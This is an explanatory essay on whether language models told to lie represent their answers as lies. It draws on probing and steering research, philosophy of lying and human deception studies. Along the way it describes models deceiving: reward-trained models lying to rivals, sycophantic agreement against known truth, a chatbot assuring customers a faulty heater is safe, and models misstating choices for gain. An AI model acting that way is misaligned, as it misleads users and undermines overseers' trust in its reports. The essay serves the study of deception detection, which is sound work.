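# Do language models that are told to lie know that they are lying?

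## What does it mean to ask whether a model knows it is lying?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and a chat assistant built on one answers questions by continuing a conversation. When asked for the capital of Australia, such an assistant answers "Canberra". If the question begins with "Tell a lie", it usually names another city, such as Sydney. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to study Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose internal computations anyone can inspect.

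This report calls "Sydney" an instructed lie, meaning a false answer that the model gives because the prompt asks for one, to a question it answers correctly when asked plainly. Despite the name, whether a falsehood told on request is a lie depends on how one defines lying. An instructed lie differs from a mistake, where the model has no right answer to depart from, and from an unprompted lie, where the model states a falsehood against its evidence without being asked for one. In an example of an unprompted lie from Huan and colleagues, a model playing a salesperson misdescribes the product because its goal is to sell.

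Language models give false answers when told to lie, but there is dispute about what happens inside them between the question and the answer. A person told to lie about the capital of Australia thinks of Canberra, sees that Sydney is wrong, and says "Sydney" for that reason. Something similar may or may not happen in the network, and this matters to anyone who wants to build a lie detector that works from a model's internal state. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes pairs of honest and deceptive instructions as the standard training data for such detectors. A detector trained on instructed lies will catch other lies only if both kinds have something in common in the model's internal state.

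### Three accounts of "Sydney"

On the override account, the model does roughly what the person does. It represents that the capital is Canberra, represents that "Sydney" conflicts with this, and answers "Sydney" because of that conflict. Much of the research literature already uses similar terms. Huan and colleagues define lying as knowingly generating falsehoods to achieve some further objective, and the title *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies the same account to models that flatter their users.

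The contrast account assumes less. A model asked for the antonym of "hot" has to process "hot" to answer "cold", but we wouldn't conclude that it was hiding anything. An instruction to lie about Australia's capital might work the same way, with the model finding the capital and then naming a different Australian city. On this account, the model uses the truth to compute its answer but doesn't represent anything as a lie.

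The role account applies "knows it is lying" to the character a model plays rather than to the model itself. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a dialogue system continues the text as a speaker of the described kind would, with no authentic voice underneath. Strictly speaking, then, it has no beliefs to contradict. When it plays a helpful assistant and a user asks for the capital of France, it answers "Paris" to stay in character. By the same reasoning, if asked for the capital of Australia, it would answer "Canberra" when playing a helpful assistant and "Sydney" when playing someone obliging a request for a lie.

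The best illustration in "Role play with large language models" is the game of twenty questions. A model that claims to have thought of an object will sometimes name a different one if the user regenerates its final answer, and the new object fits all the earlier replies equally well. So the model never picked one. This is a good reason not to infer that a model has a private thought from its fluent talk about one. But the example only partly applies to a model told to lie about Australia's capital, because the model still answers "Canberra" each time it is asked the plain question.

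Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, defend a stronger version of this view. They attribute beliefs to "the Assistant", a character that training refines, and hold that the network must model this character's psychology, including its beliefs, to write what it says. They also describe how a system could deceive without any character in it lying. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate Alice pretending not to know, or it might switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up.

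The answer "Sydney" could likewise come from a character who knows it is false or from one who believes Sydney is the capital. The role account is therefore not quite a direct alternative to the other two, because it concerns whose knowledge is at issue, while they concern the computation. A network that simulates a knowing liar in detail may well represent that character's answer as false, in which case the override account would apply within the role.

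### From the question to the word

Choosing between these accounts requires knowing roughly how a language model works. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then draws one, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The model processes a chat as one long sequence, in which marker tokens separate the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant"), the user's turn and the assistant's turn. The instruction to lie can appear in the system prompt or in the user's turn. Experimenters can also write the assistant's answer themselves, which is called prefilling, and study how the model processes words it did not generate.

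Inside the network, every token gets a long list of numbers, a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Huan and colleagues write the update at each layer as a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the position just before the answer can receive information from both "Australia" and "lie". It consists of many parallel units called heads, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 in total. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each token position separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. These vectors and the intermediate outputs are the model's activations. The network's weights are the same in the honest and lying runs, so whatever causes the model to answer "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" must show up in the activations.

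A linear probe is the simplest instrument for looking at them. Researchers collect activations for statements whose truth they know and fit a weighted sum:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of fitted weights, b is a constant, and a high score means "true". In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, for example, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fitted their probe on 800 true and 800 false statements. If such a probe works on new statements, w is a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

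The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If a probe's AUROC is 0.05, its scores are closely related to truth but rank statements backwards, so reversing their sign raises the AUROC to 0.95.

Probes only read a model's activations, so researchers have to interfere with a component to learn whether it matters for the answer. In ablation, they switch the component off, for instance by setting a head's output to zero, and check whether the model's answer changes from "Sydney" back to "Canberra". In patching, they replace the component's activations in the lying run with those recorded in the honest run. In steering, they add a multiple of a chosen direction v to the activations h while the model generates, giving h + λv, where the number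 λ sets the strength of the change and whether it goes along v or against it.

### Four senses of "knows"

With these instruments, the question whether the model knows it is lying splits into four, each asking for more than the one before.

1. The truth is readable: a probe can recover it from the activations while the model answers "Sydney".
2. The truth is used: it plays a part in producing "Sydney", and altering it inside the network would alter the answer.
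3. The falsehood is marked: the model represents its own answer as false, or as dishonest.
4. The lie is reportable: the model can say that its answer was false, and says so on the strength of what it represents.

On the contrast account, the truth can be read from the model and the model uses it, but the model doesn't mark the falsehood as false. The override account is correct only if the model does mark it and the mark helps cause the answer.

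Being able to read the truth from a model's activations is only weak evidence that the model knows it is lying. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had models play a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, that the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe could recover the bit perfectly while the model was answering the rival falsely. But Jayabahu points out that the probe may be reading a leftover copy of the bit from the prompt, and he claims only that the bit can be decoded, not that the model believes it.

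He also tried to steer models with the direction he had found. In a model that he had trained by reward to deceive rivals, pushing along that direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. A harder push on a different model changed many answers, but a constant push in one direction may favour the answer "1" whatever the truth is. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it don't always go together. A failed push doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the truth, since it may rely on another representation of the same fact. But it does show that a probe's accuracy isn't enough to establish that the network uses the information the probe detects.

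A model told to lie does not necessarily have to use the truth. Asked for the capital of Australia, it could name an Australian city at random and would nearly always say something false. On true/false questions, however, a random guess is right half the time, so if a model is reliably wrong, the truth must be influencing its output somewhere. This is a good reason to study lying with true/false tasks. It also gives the contrast account some initial support, since the model needs the truth whether or not it represents that it is lying.

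The accounts disagree about the marked falsehood, which is also the hardest to test. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with probes of their hidden states. Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the model was uncertain. Even when both were confident, the paper called a disagreement "necessary but insufficient" for the model to believe one thing and choose to say another. Such a disagreement shows that the network represents a truth that differs from its output, but it doesn't show that the network registers the difference.

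A language model might know that it is lying even if no single variable inside it represents the lie. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates intentional descriptions (the model believes, the model deceives) from algorithmic ones (this direction, that circuit). It acknowledges that the two sometimes match neatly. Some models, for example, have a direction in their activations that reliably triggers a refusal. But the two don't have to match. A chess program that searches a tree of moves knows that one move is better than another, but this knowledge is spread across the whole search. If lying were like that, the override account could be true even if every probe for a lie variable found nothing. A probe that does find something needs to be checked against known cases, but Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating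 a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

A model's "yes" to "Did you lie?" after it answers "Sydney" doesn't by itself show that it knew it was lying. The conversation already contains the instruction to lie and the wrong city, so the model can reach "yes" by reading the transcript, as a stranger could. The "yes" counts as knowledge here only if it rests on what the model represented about its own answer.

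None of the four senses requires conscious experience. They concern information and its effects: whether a probe recovers a fact, whether a component changes an answer, whether the network encodes a mismatch, and whether a report depends on that encoding. The literature mostly separates these questions from consciousness too. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for certain probe scores and behaviours, and Marks and colleagues discuss the Assistant's psychology without deciding whether it is conscious.

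### Four cases and what a probe might read in them

The Canberra question can be posed as a true/false task. The model sees a statement, is told to answer honestly or to lie, and must reply with one word.

| Statement | Truth of the statement | Instruction | Word the model must output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | true | answer honestly | "true" |
| "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | true | lie | "false" |
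| "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | false | answer honestly | "false" |
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | false | lie | "true" |

A probe might detect the truth of the statement, the instruction or the output word, and each of these divides the four cases into different pairs. The two Canberra cases have the same truth value, the two lies have the same instruction, and the honest Canberra case has the same output word as the Sydney lie.

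A truth probe trained only on honest cases may learn the model's output word instead of the truth, because in those cases the statement is true exactly when the output word is "true". When applied to lies, a probe that learned the output word ranks every case backwards, and someone who takes it for a truth probe will conclude that the model has stopped representing the truth. Jayabahu got this result with a reward-trained version of Google's Gemma-2-9B. A probe fitted on ally trials scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe fitted on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe also had more training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating truth from the output word.

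Fitting on all four cases also prevents a linear probe from recovering truth using only the instruction and the output word. If the score is a·word + b·instruction + c, with word = 1 for "true" and instruction = 1 for "lie", it must be positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The Canberra cases require a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, which add up to a + b + 2c > 0. The Sydney cases require c < 0 and a + b + c < 0, which add up to a + b + 2c < 0. No numbers satisfy both. A linear probe that recovers truth in all four cases must therefore use information beyond the instruction and the word, though this still shows only that the truth is readable.

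The table is less help with the marked falsehood. If the model obeys, its answer is false exactly when it is told to lie, so a probe for "my answer is false" and a probe for "the prompt says to lie" have identical training labels. Jayabahu calculates that when both instructions are equally common, the two labels agree at a rate of ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂], where d₁ is how often the model lies under the honest instruction and d₂ is how often it lies under the deceptive one. The rate is 0.9 for a model that never lies under the honest instruction and lies 80 per cent of the time under the deceptive one, and 1 for a model that always obeys. He also found that probes could tell the two instructions apart over inserted responses that contained no answer.

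Instruction pairs share this ambiguity. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes trained on them as targeting the intent to lie more than the lie itself. The paper also cites AUROCs above 0.96 for one such probe on tests that included simulated insider trading, which would be surprising if the probe had learned only the wording of the instructions.

Prefilling a model's answer can separate an order to lie from a false answer. For example, a researcher can tell the model to lie about whether Canberra is Australia's capital, then write the truthful answer "true" into its turn. But the model did not produce that answer, and answers now also differ in whether they obey the order. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested how much obedience matters by asking for 7 + 6 in square brackets and comparing a correct sum in round brackets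 with a wrong one in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes they tested tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as more truthful, and the exception gave reversed readings on other tests. Their own probe, whose training data included prefilled right and wrong answers under orders to answer wrongly, separated the two perfectly. However, it learned from labels of factual correctness, and a network could register that "Sydney" is incorrect without representing it as its own lie.

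## Is a falsehood told on request a lie?

Even if a network represents "Sydney" as incorrect and gives that answer for that reason, it might not be lying. Lying requires more than saying something known to be false. Most of the further conditions philosophers have proposed concern whether the listener expects the truth and what the speaker wants her to believe. A user who types "Tell a lie" probably doesn't expect the truth, and the answer may not be meant to deceive her.

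### What lying requires

No definition of lying has universal support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted one has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

A lie doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta wants to mislead his interrogators, so he tells them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is with his cousins. But the comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. On the traditional definition Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true.

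Most of the dispute is about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. The philosopher Thomas Carson, who thinks it doesn't, describes a student who cheated in an exam and denies it to the dean. The student doesn't intend the dean to believe him. He denies it because the dean only punishes students who confess. Carson's other example is a witness who testifies falsely out of fear of the defendant, although the evidence is so strong that he doesn't intend anyone to believe him. Philosophers call such statements bald-faced lies. If they are lies, a speaker can lie without trying to deceive anyone.

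Carson's definition of lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. On his view, you lie if you make a false statement that you don't believe, in a setting where making it amounts to vouching for its truth. Don Fallis (2009) says you lie if you state something you believe to be false while believing that a conversational rule against such statements is in effect. This definition wrongly counts some sarcasm as lying. When Mark Antony calls Brutus an honourable man, he breaks the rule while it is in effect, but he does so openly, to convey the opposite. Fallis later required that the speaker intend to communicate something false.

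These replacements have difficulty with the cases that motivated them. Carson accepts that two cynical negotiators, each of whom expects the other to misstate his highest offer, are not lying, because neither vouches for anything. But if the dean already knows the student cheated, it's hard to see how the student vouches for his innocence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites critics who think the student and the witness do intend to deceive. Fallis (2010), in *Lying and Deception*, mentions that the traditional view has a fallback. Even if lying doesn't require an intention to deceive, its definition may still capture the kind of lie philosophers mainly care about.

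Someone can also say false things because she doesn't care whether they are true. Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1986) defines bullshit by this indifference. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits the purpose. A model that responded to "Tell a lie" with a random Australian city would be closer to the bullshitter, and one that is reliably wrong on true/false questions closer to the liar.

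At least one definition written for AI ignores this distinction. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines an AI "lie" as a false statement that has been strongly selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no pressure towards truth. The definition leaves out belief because it's unclear how to ascribe beliefs to most AI systems, and because the harm of a falsehood doesn't depend on whether the system believed it. Much of what Frankfurt calls bullshit would count as lying under this definition. It may be a sensible basis for regulation, but a system could meet it without knowing anything, so it can't help decide whether a model knows that it is lying.

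### When the listener gave the order

A user types "Tell a lie: what is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "Sydney". If its consistent answer to the plain question, "Canberra", counts as a belief, which is disputed, then "Sydney" contradicts that belief. The answer is also addressed to someone. But the model can fulfil the request without making the user believe that Sydney is the capital, since she asked for a falsehood and will take the answer as one.

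On a true/false question, the answer may even inform her. If she tells the model to lie about "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and it replies "false", she can work out that the statement is true, provided she trusts the model to obey. They are using a code in which "true" and "false" have swapped meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats some polite untruths the same way. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" isn't lying if he expects the visitor to understand it as "Madam doesn't want to see you".

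A falsehood told on request also isn't a lie under definitions that don't require an intention to deceive. The user has asked the model not to tell the truth, so the model doesn't vouch for "Sydney", and the rule against false statements is no longer in effect. Andreas Stokke defines lying as proposing that something the speaker believes is false become common ground, which is what everyone accepts for the purposes of the conversation. The model's answer doesn't fit that definition either, unless the user wants to carry on as if Sydney were the capital, in which case the two of them are arguably just pretending.

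Bald-faced lies are a weak objection to this verdict, because the user told the model that it could say false things, whereas the dean gave the student no such permission. Both the user and the dean know that they are hearing a falsehood, but the user's permission does more to excuse it than her knowledge does. Jennifer Saul discusses an intermediate case, in which a totalitarian state forces people to recite praise that neither they nor their listeners believe. She finds it somewhat reasonable to say that these are not genuine lies, but she calls the case tricky.

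Hugo Grotius held that a lie violates the listener's right to judge freely. Someone who has expressly consented to hear untruths has given up that right, so telling them one is not a lie. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar rule for Anthropic's language model, Claude. Its honesty norms cover sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true, but not performative assertions, which both parties know don't directly express the speaker's views. Claude therefore doesn't break the norms if it lies to a user who has asked it to. This rule describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, so it isn't evidence of how Claude represents a falsehood that a user has requested.

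"Sydney" would be a lie on an older view, held by Augustine and Aquinas, that any statement the speaker believes to be false is a lie. Aquinas included false statements made as jokes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no contemporary philosopher defends this position, but some computer scientists still use something like it for practical reasons. For example, the program in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) uses a mismatch between what a speaker believes and what it says as a stand-in for dishonest intention.

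We can also avoid arguing about a model's intentions by asking what a falsehood achieves. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, borrow this approach from research on animal behaviour. They call an output deceptive if it contradicts a truth available to the model and would serve the goals in the model's instructions if a recipient believed and acted on it. The answer "Sydney" doesn't meet this definition when the user has asked for a lie, because giving it completes the model's task, whatever the user does next.

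Their experiment shows how much the recipient can matter. They had 18 models play games in which the model chose one of two actions and sent the other player a message about its choice, with no instruction to deceive. In one version the other player had already moved, so a false message could no longer influence anything. Across conditions, models were generally more likely to misstate their choice when doing so could benefit them. A model told to answer falsely has no comparable reason to consider the listener's situation.

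### An actor, a quiz writer, a spokesperson and a chatbot

An actor who says "I never met her" on stage is not lying, even if he met the actress years ago, because he isn't trying to convince the audience of anything. But suppose he delivers a line about his life being too short so that the audience will think he is really dying. This is a lie under the traditional definition, but not under definitions that require an assertion, because a line in a play isn't one.

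A quiz writer who needs wrong options for "What is the capital of Australia?" writes down "Sydney" and "Melbourne". She chooses them because she knows they are wrong, and she wants them to be plausible enough to tempt someone. But she doesn't assert them, since everyone who takes the quiz knows that most of the options are false.

The quiz writer fits the override account. If researchers found the same thing inside a language model, they would have shown that it knowingly produces falsehoods, which would contradict the contrast account. To show that it lies, they would also need evidence about how the model represents its listener and what it is trying to achieve.

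A spokesperson who reads a false statement to reporters is also following orders, but they come from her employer, not from the reporters. If she knows the statement is false and wants the reporters to believe it, she is lying by every definition above except Grotius's, which also requires that the reporters have a right to the truth. Her employer's instruction gives her a motive for lying but doesn't excuse it. If she believes the statement, she isn't lying, but Evans and colleagues point out that we might still say the company has lied.

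It's also possible that she is only speaking for someone else. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) discusses two ways of doing this. Someone who only reads from a script passes on another person's assertion and arguably makes none of her own, while someone who can choose her words does make assertions, at least about what her employer believes, and is answerable for them.

Suppose a company uses the system prompt to tell its chatbot that the company's heater has a known fault and that the chatbot should assure customers it has none. A customer asks whether the heater is safe, and the chatbot says yes. This is an instructed lie in the sense used here, just as "Sydney" is, but the customer expects the truth and has not agreed to be told anything else. The company, which is the chatbot's operator, is certainly trying to deceive her. Whether the model is lying too depends on whether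 it is more like the mouthpiece or the spokesperson who knows what she is doing. Anthropic also treats the two requests differently, since a user may ask Claude for a lie but an operator may not have it give users false information that could deceive them.

It matters where an experimenter puts the instruction. "Tell a lie" in the user's turn makes the listener a party to the falsehood, but "Lie to the user" in the system prompt, followed by an innocent question, does not. In Jayabahu's game, where the model hides a secret bit from a rival, the rival isn't a party to the falsehood either. Only researchers read the answers in all of these experiments, and they are not fooled, but this doesn't rule out lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can lie to a waxed dummy that one has mistaken for a person, and that a lie is still a lie if the listener doesn't believe it. Whether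 an answer is a lie would depend on whether the model represents a listener who doesn't know the truth.

### Can a language model assert anything?

All of this assumes that a model can make assertions. Bernard Williams objected in 1973 to saying that a machine asserts things, because the concept of assertion involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. If a language model can't do that, it can't lie or sincerely tell the truth.

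Williams and Bayne collect further objections. A model trained only on text may not understand what its sentences are about. On the philosopher Paul Grice's classic account, an asserter intends the hearer to believe her, partly because the hearer recognises that intention, and this requires some grasp of other minds. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn add that an asserter must have something to lose by being unreliable. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report errors. It responds to complaints, but losing credibility isn't bad for it, so it doesn't assert the temperature. They argue that current chatbots are in the same position.

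On the other side, developers fine-tune chatbots to be informative, and people use them because they often are. Chatbots also defend their claims, explain them, and withdraw them when proven wrong. They also seem to switch between kinds of speech. People worry when a chatbot gives a false answer to a factual question, but not when it puts the same false sentence in a short story they asked for.

This last argument also counts against calling "Sydney" a lie. If asking for a story changes the kind of speech, asking for a lie presumably does too. One could therefore accept that the model asserts "Canberra" when asked plainly but deny that it asserts "Sydney" when told to lie.

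Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are proto-asserters. They compare a chatbot to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. The toddler has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and those only in part. If assertion comes in degrees like this, lying probably does too. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that the label may matter less than it seems. Even if chatbots only make "quasi-assertions", people might gain knowledge from them in the usual way, as long as an earlier information state reliably causes what the chatbot says. The label may also matter less for falsehoods, because one can ask which information states caused the answer "Sydney" whatever one calls it.

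Shanahan and colleagues compare a dialogue system to an actor. An actor has her own beliefs offstage, and we judge her lines against them. On their view a dialogue system has nothing comparable, so it is performing when it answers "Canberra" as much as when it answers "Sydney", and "honest" and "lying" describe only the characters it plays. Playing a role doesn't always excuse a falsehood. A con artist plays a role too, and he is a liar because his victim doesn't know it. The customer asking about the heater is in the victim's position, whether or not the chatbot is role-playing.

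Some recent evidence bears on whether models can tell an assertion from a recitation. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true but makes no sense as an assertion, because someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it. If she is only reading "It is raining" aloud, she can sensibly add that she doesn't believe it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences of this form, built from 200 statements, and asked whether what the speaker said made sense.

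In one version, a speaker called Robin sincerely says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In another, she says the same words after a teacher asks her to read a sentence from a worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add a comment of her own. The models accepted Robin's words more often in the worksheet version, by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. The increase depended mostly on the sentence being on the worksheet. When Robin instead said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which wasn't on the worksheet, the classroom setting lowered acceptance by 4 points with reasoning and raised it by 10 without.

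Most of these models, then, distinguish between asserting something and reading it out. It's less clear that they do so by reasoning about the speaker's beliefs. When Zheng and colleagues asked the models what Robin would say in various situations, most answered that she would assert only what she believed. But when asked which situations could have led her to say that odd sentence, they often accepted ones in which, according to their other answers, she would never say it. Moore's name appeared in the reasoning text of some models more than 89 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about such sentences instead of reasoning about the speaker. A model might also apply the distinction to its own "Sydney" and treat it as a recitation, but the experiment didn't test this because it covered only Robin's statements.

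### People who lie on instruction

Psychologists had a similar argument about human experiments. In a typical study, participants answer questions while a machine records their brain activity, and a cue, such as the colour of the text, signals when to answer falsely. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* reports that Kamila Sip and colleagues objected in 2008 that nobody tells a real deceiver when to deceive. A participant who gives a false answer on cue is complying with the experimenter, who knows that the answer is false.

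*Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials during the preparation and execution* concedes that these experiments leave out the motives and emotions of real lying, but says that they isolate its key cognitive components. This defence is reasonable if lying consists of separable parts, one of which is giving an answer that one knows to be wrong. But it gives no reason to think that knowingly giving a wrong answer is enough to count as lying.

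The brain-imaging experiment in *Decoding the processing of lying using functional connectivity MRI* distinguished lying from giving false answers on request. Participants picked three pictures and then answered whether each picture on a screen was one of theirs. In the "true" condition they answered honestly, and in the "inverse" condition they always gave the opposite answer. In the "lie" condition they had to devise a strategy for deceiving others without detection, which could include answering some questions truthfully. By this classification, a language model that answers every question falsely on request is in the inverse condition, because it isn't trying to avoid detection and any true answer would violate its instruction.

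The audience can also affect brain activity during deception. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, Sip, Carmel and colleagues (2013) studied how participants' beliefs about a lie detector affected their deception. *Deception research today* reports that brain activity differed more between false and true answers when participants believed that the detector was on. A matching experiment on language models would keep the question and the false answer the same and change only the prompt's description of who is listening.

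Other researchers have let people cheat without telling them to. *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information* describes a study in which participants earned money by reporting that they had predicted a coin flip correctly, so they could profit by lying. Participants showed strong activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when they had this chance. The activity may not reflect the effort of suppressing the truth, because researchers have disagreed about whether honesty or dishonesty takes effort. *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating* describes the "Will" hypothesis, that honesty requires self-control, and the "Grace" hypothesis, that dishonesty does.

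Work by Speer and colleagues suggests that whether honesty or dishonesty is the default depends on the person. According to *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, a commentary on their study, more activity in a brain region involved in holding back responses was associated with less cheating among frequent cheaters and more cheating among people who were usually honest. The region seems to help people act against their habits. Response times in an experiment cited by *Deception research today* fit this explanation, since people who had to lie more often showed a smaller difference in speed between lies and truths.

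Brain studies can confuse lying with acting against a habit, and studies of language models could easily do the same. Developers train chat assistants to answer correctly, so a prompt that asks for a falsehood also asks for unusual behaviour. A probe that separates honest answers from instructed lies might be detecting unusual behaviour rather than lying, in which case it could miss deception by a model that deceives routinely. Researchers could check for this by including prompts that ask for something equally unusual but true.

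In the human debate, nobody doubted that the people in the scanner had beliefs and could lie. Critics doubted only that they were lying when they pressed a button on cue. With a language model, it's also an open question whether it has a belief that the false answer contradicts.

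## When does a model believe something other than what it says?

Almost every definition of lying that researchers apply to language models requires the model's statement to contradict something the model believes. The definition in *Truthful AI* is an exception. Researchers can't look up what a model believes, so they need a standard for attributing beliefs to it. On one view, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it helps predict what it does. On the other, the system must have an inner state that carries the belief's content and functions as a belief.

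### Prediction or inner state

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the first approach the intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, and it has those beliefs to the extent that treating it this way helps us predict its behaviour. Smith and Chughtai adopt this view and point out that programmers already reason this way. A programmer who decides that Google's Gemini "thinks" her project uses a different software tool will correct the mistake in the prompt and often get better answers.

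The second approach is representationalism. Smith and Chughtai explain that on this view an explicit inner representation is both necessary and sufficient for belief, while on the intentional stance it may be sufficient but isn't necessary. The two views differ on a machine that looks up every response in an enormous table. If the stored responses are those of a skilled liar, we could predict the machine's behaviour by attributing beliefs and plans to it, but nothing in the table represents that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A detector that reads inner states would therefore find nothing in the machine, however deceptive its behaviour looked. No real model works like this, because the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

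The intentional stance is easier to apply to animals than to language models, because we know roughly what animals want. If we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often guess the third, but with a model we may know only the action. A model that answers "Sydney" may believe Canberra is the capital and want to say something false, or it may believe Sydney is the capital and want to be honest. In a chat, a model's only actions are its statements, so we can't compare what it says with what it does, as we can with a person. If it says "Canberra" in one conversation and "Sydney" in another, we know that it contradicted itself, but not that it disbelieved either answer when it gave it.

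An instruction to lie removes some of this uncertainty, because we then know what the model is supposed to be aiming at. If we assume that the model believes Canberra is the capital and is trying to obey, we can predict its answers to many questions about Australia, with and without the instruction. So on the intentional stance it's fairly easy to say that the model believes something other than what it says. But the contrast account predicts the same answers, so we can't tell from them whether the model represents its answer as a lie.

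Prediction also leaves the content of a belief somewhat open. Smith and Chughtai give the example of someone who has left his keycard at home. There may be no fact of the matter about whether he believes it's on the bed, in a coat pocket, or just somewhere in the house. Similarly, we would expect nearly the same behaviour from a model that believes "Canberra is the capital" as from one that believes "'Canberra' is the answer people accept".

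In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should look for beliefs and goals in a model's internal mechanisms. He points out that finding concepts isn't enough, because "Canberra" and "capital" could both be active in a network whether it represents that Canberra is the capital or that it isn't. Even if researchers find the whole proposition, the model might believe it, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

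Chalmers also distinguishes beliefs that are active at a given moment from those that aren't. You believe Paris is the capital of France even when you are asleep. In a neural network, he suggests, the weights would encode inactive beliefs and the activations would encode active ones. An instruction to lie doesn't change the weights, so any belief about Canberra that they encode is still there when the model answers "Sydney". The override account also requires the belief to be active then.

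Some people will object that only a mind can have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by allowing for generalised attitudes, which play some of the same roles as beliefs and desires but may not be mental. A thermostat, for example, can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70. We can likewise ask whether a model told to lie has a belief-like state that its answer contradicts.

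### Would a truth direction count as a belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree.

This direction is accurate if it sorts true statements from false ones on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But in any dataset whose answers we can check, many other properties correlate with truth, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners. The accuracy of an early set of probes fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when the test included sentences with "not", so they hadn't learned truth in general.

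Testing for coherence rules out some of the directions that don't represent belief. If "Canberra is the capital" scores as true, "Canberra is not the capital" should score as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change its score. The direction should also work for combinations such as "Canberra is the capital and Proust was French". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the answers themselves. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model with coherent beliefs shouldn't believe it's both. These tests aren't enough, because a direction that represents "most Westerners believe this" would pass many of them.

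Uniformity requires that the same direction represent truth in the same way across subjects such as capitals, arithmetic and plants. A direction whose high scores meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds. A model could represent truth differently for each subject, but then we couldn't read its beliefs about a new one. They cite some weak evidence that truth directions do vary between kinds of statement.

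Finally, the model has to use the representation as one would use a belief. In one example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. Researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using the representation.

The same test should give a different result when the model is lying, because a liar also needs true beliefs to succeed. Suppose a model is told to lie about the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and answers "false". If researchers change its representation of the statement from true to false, the model should now answer "true", accidentally telling the truth by contradicting a belief that has become false.

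This result would be good evidence that the model had a belief about Canberra and used it, but the contrast account predicts the same result. A truth direction could therefore meet all four criteria even in a model that does not represent anything as a lie.

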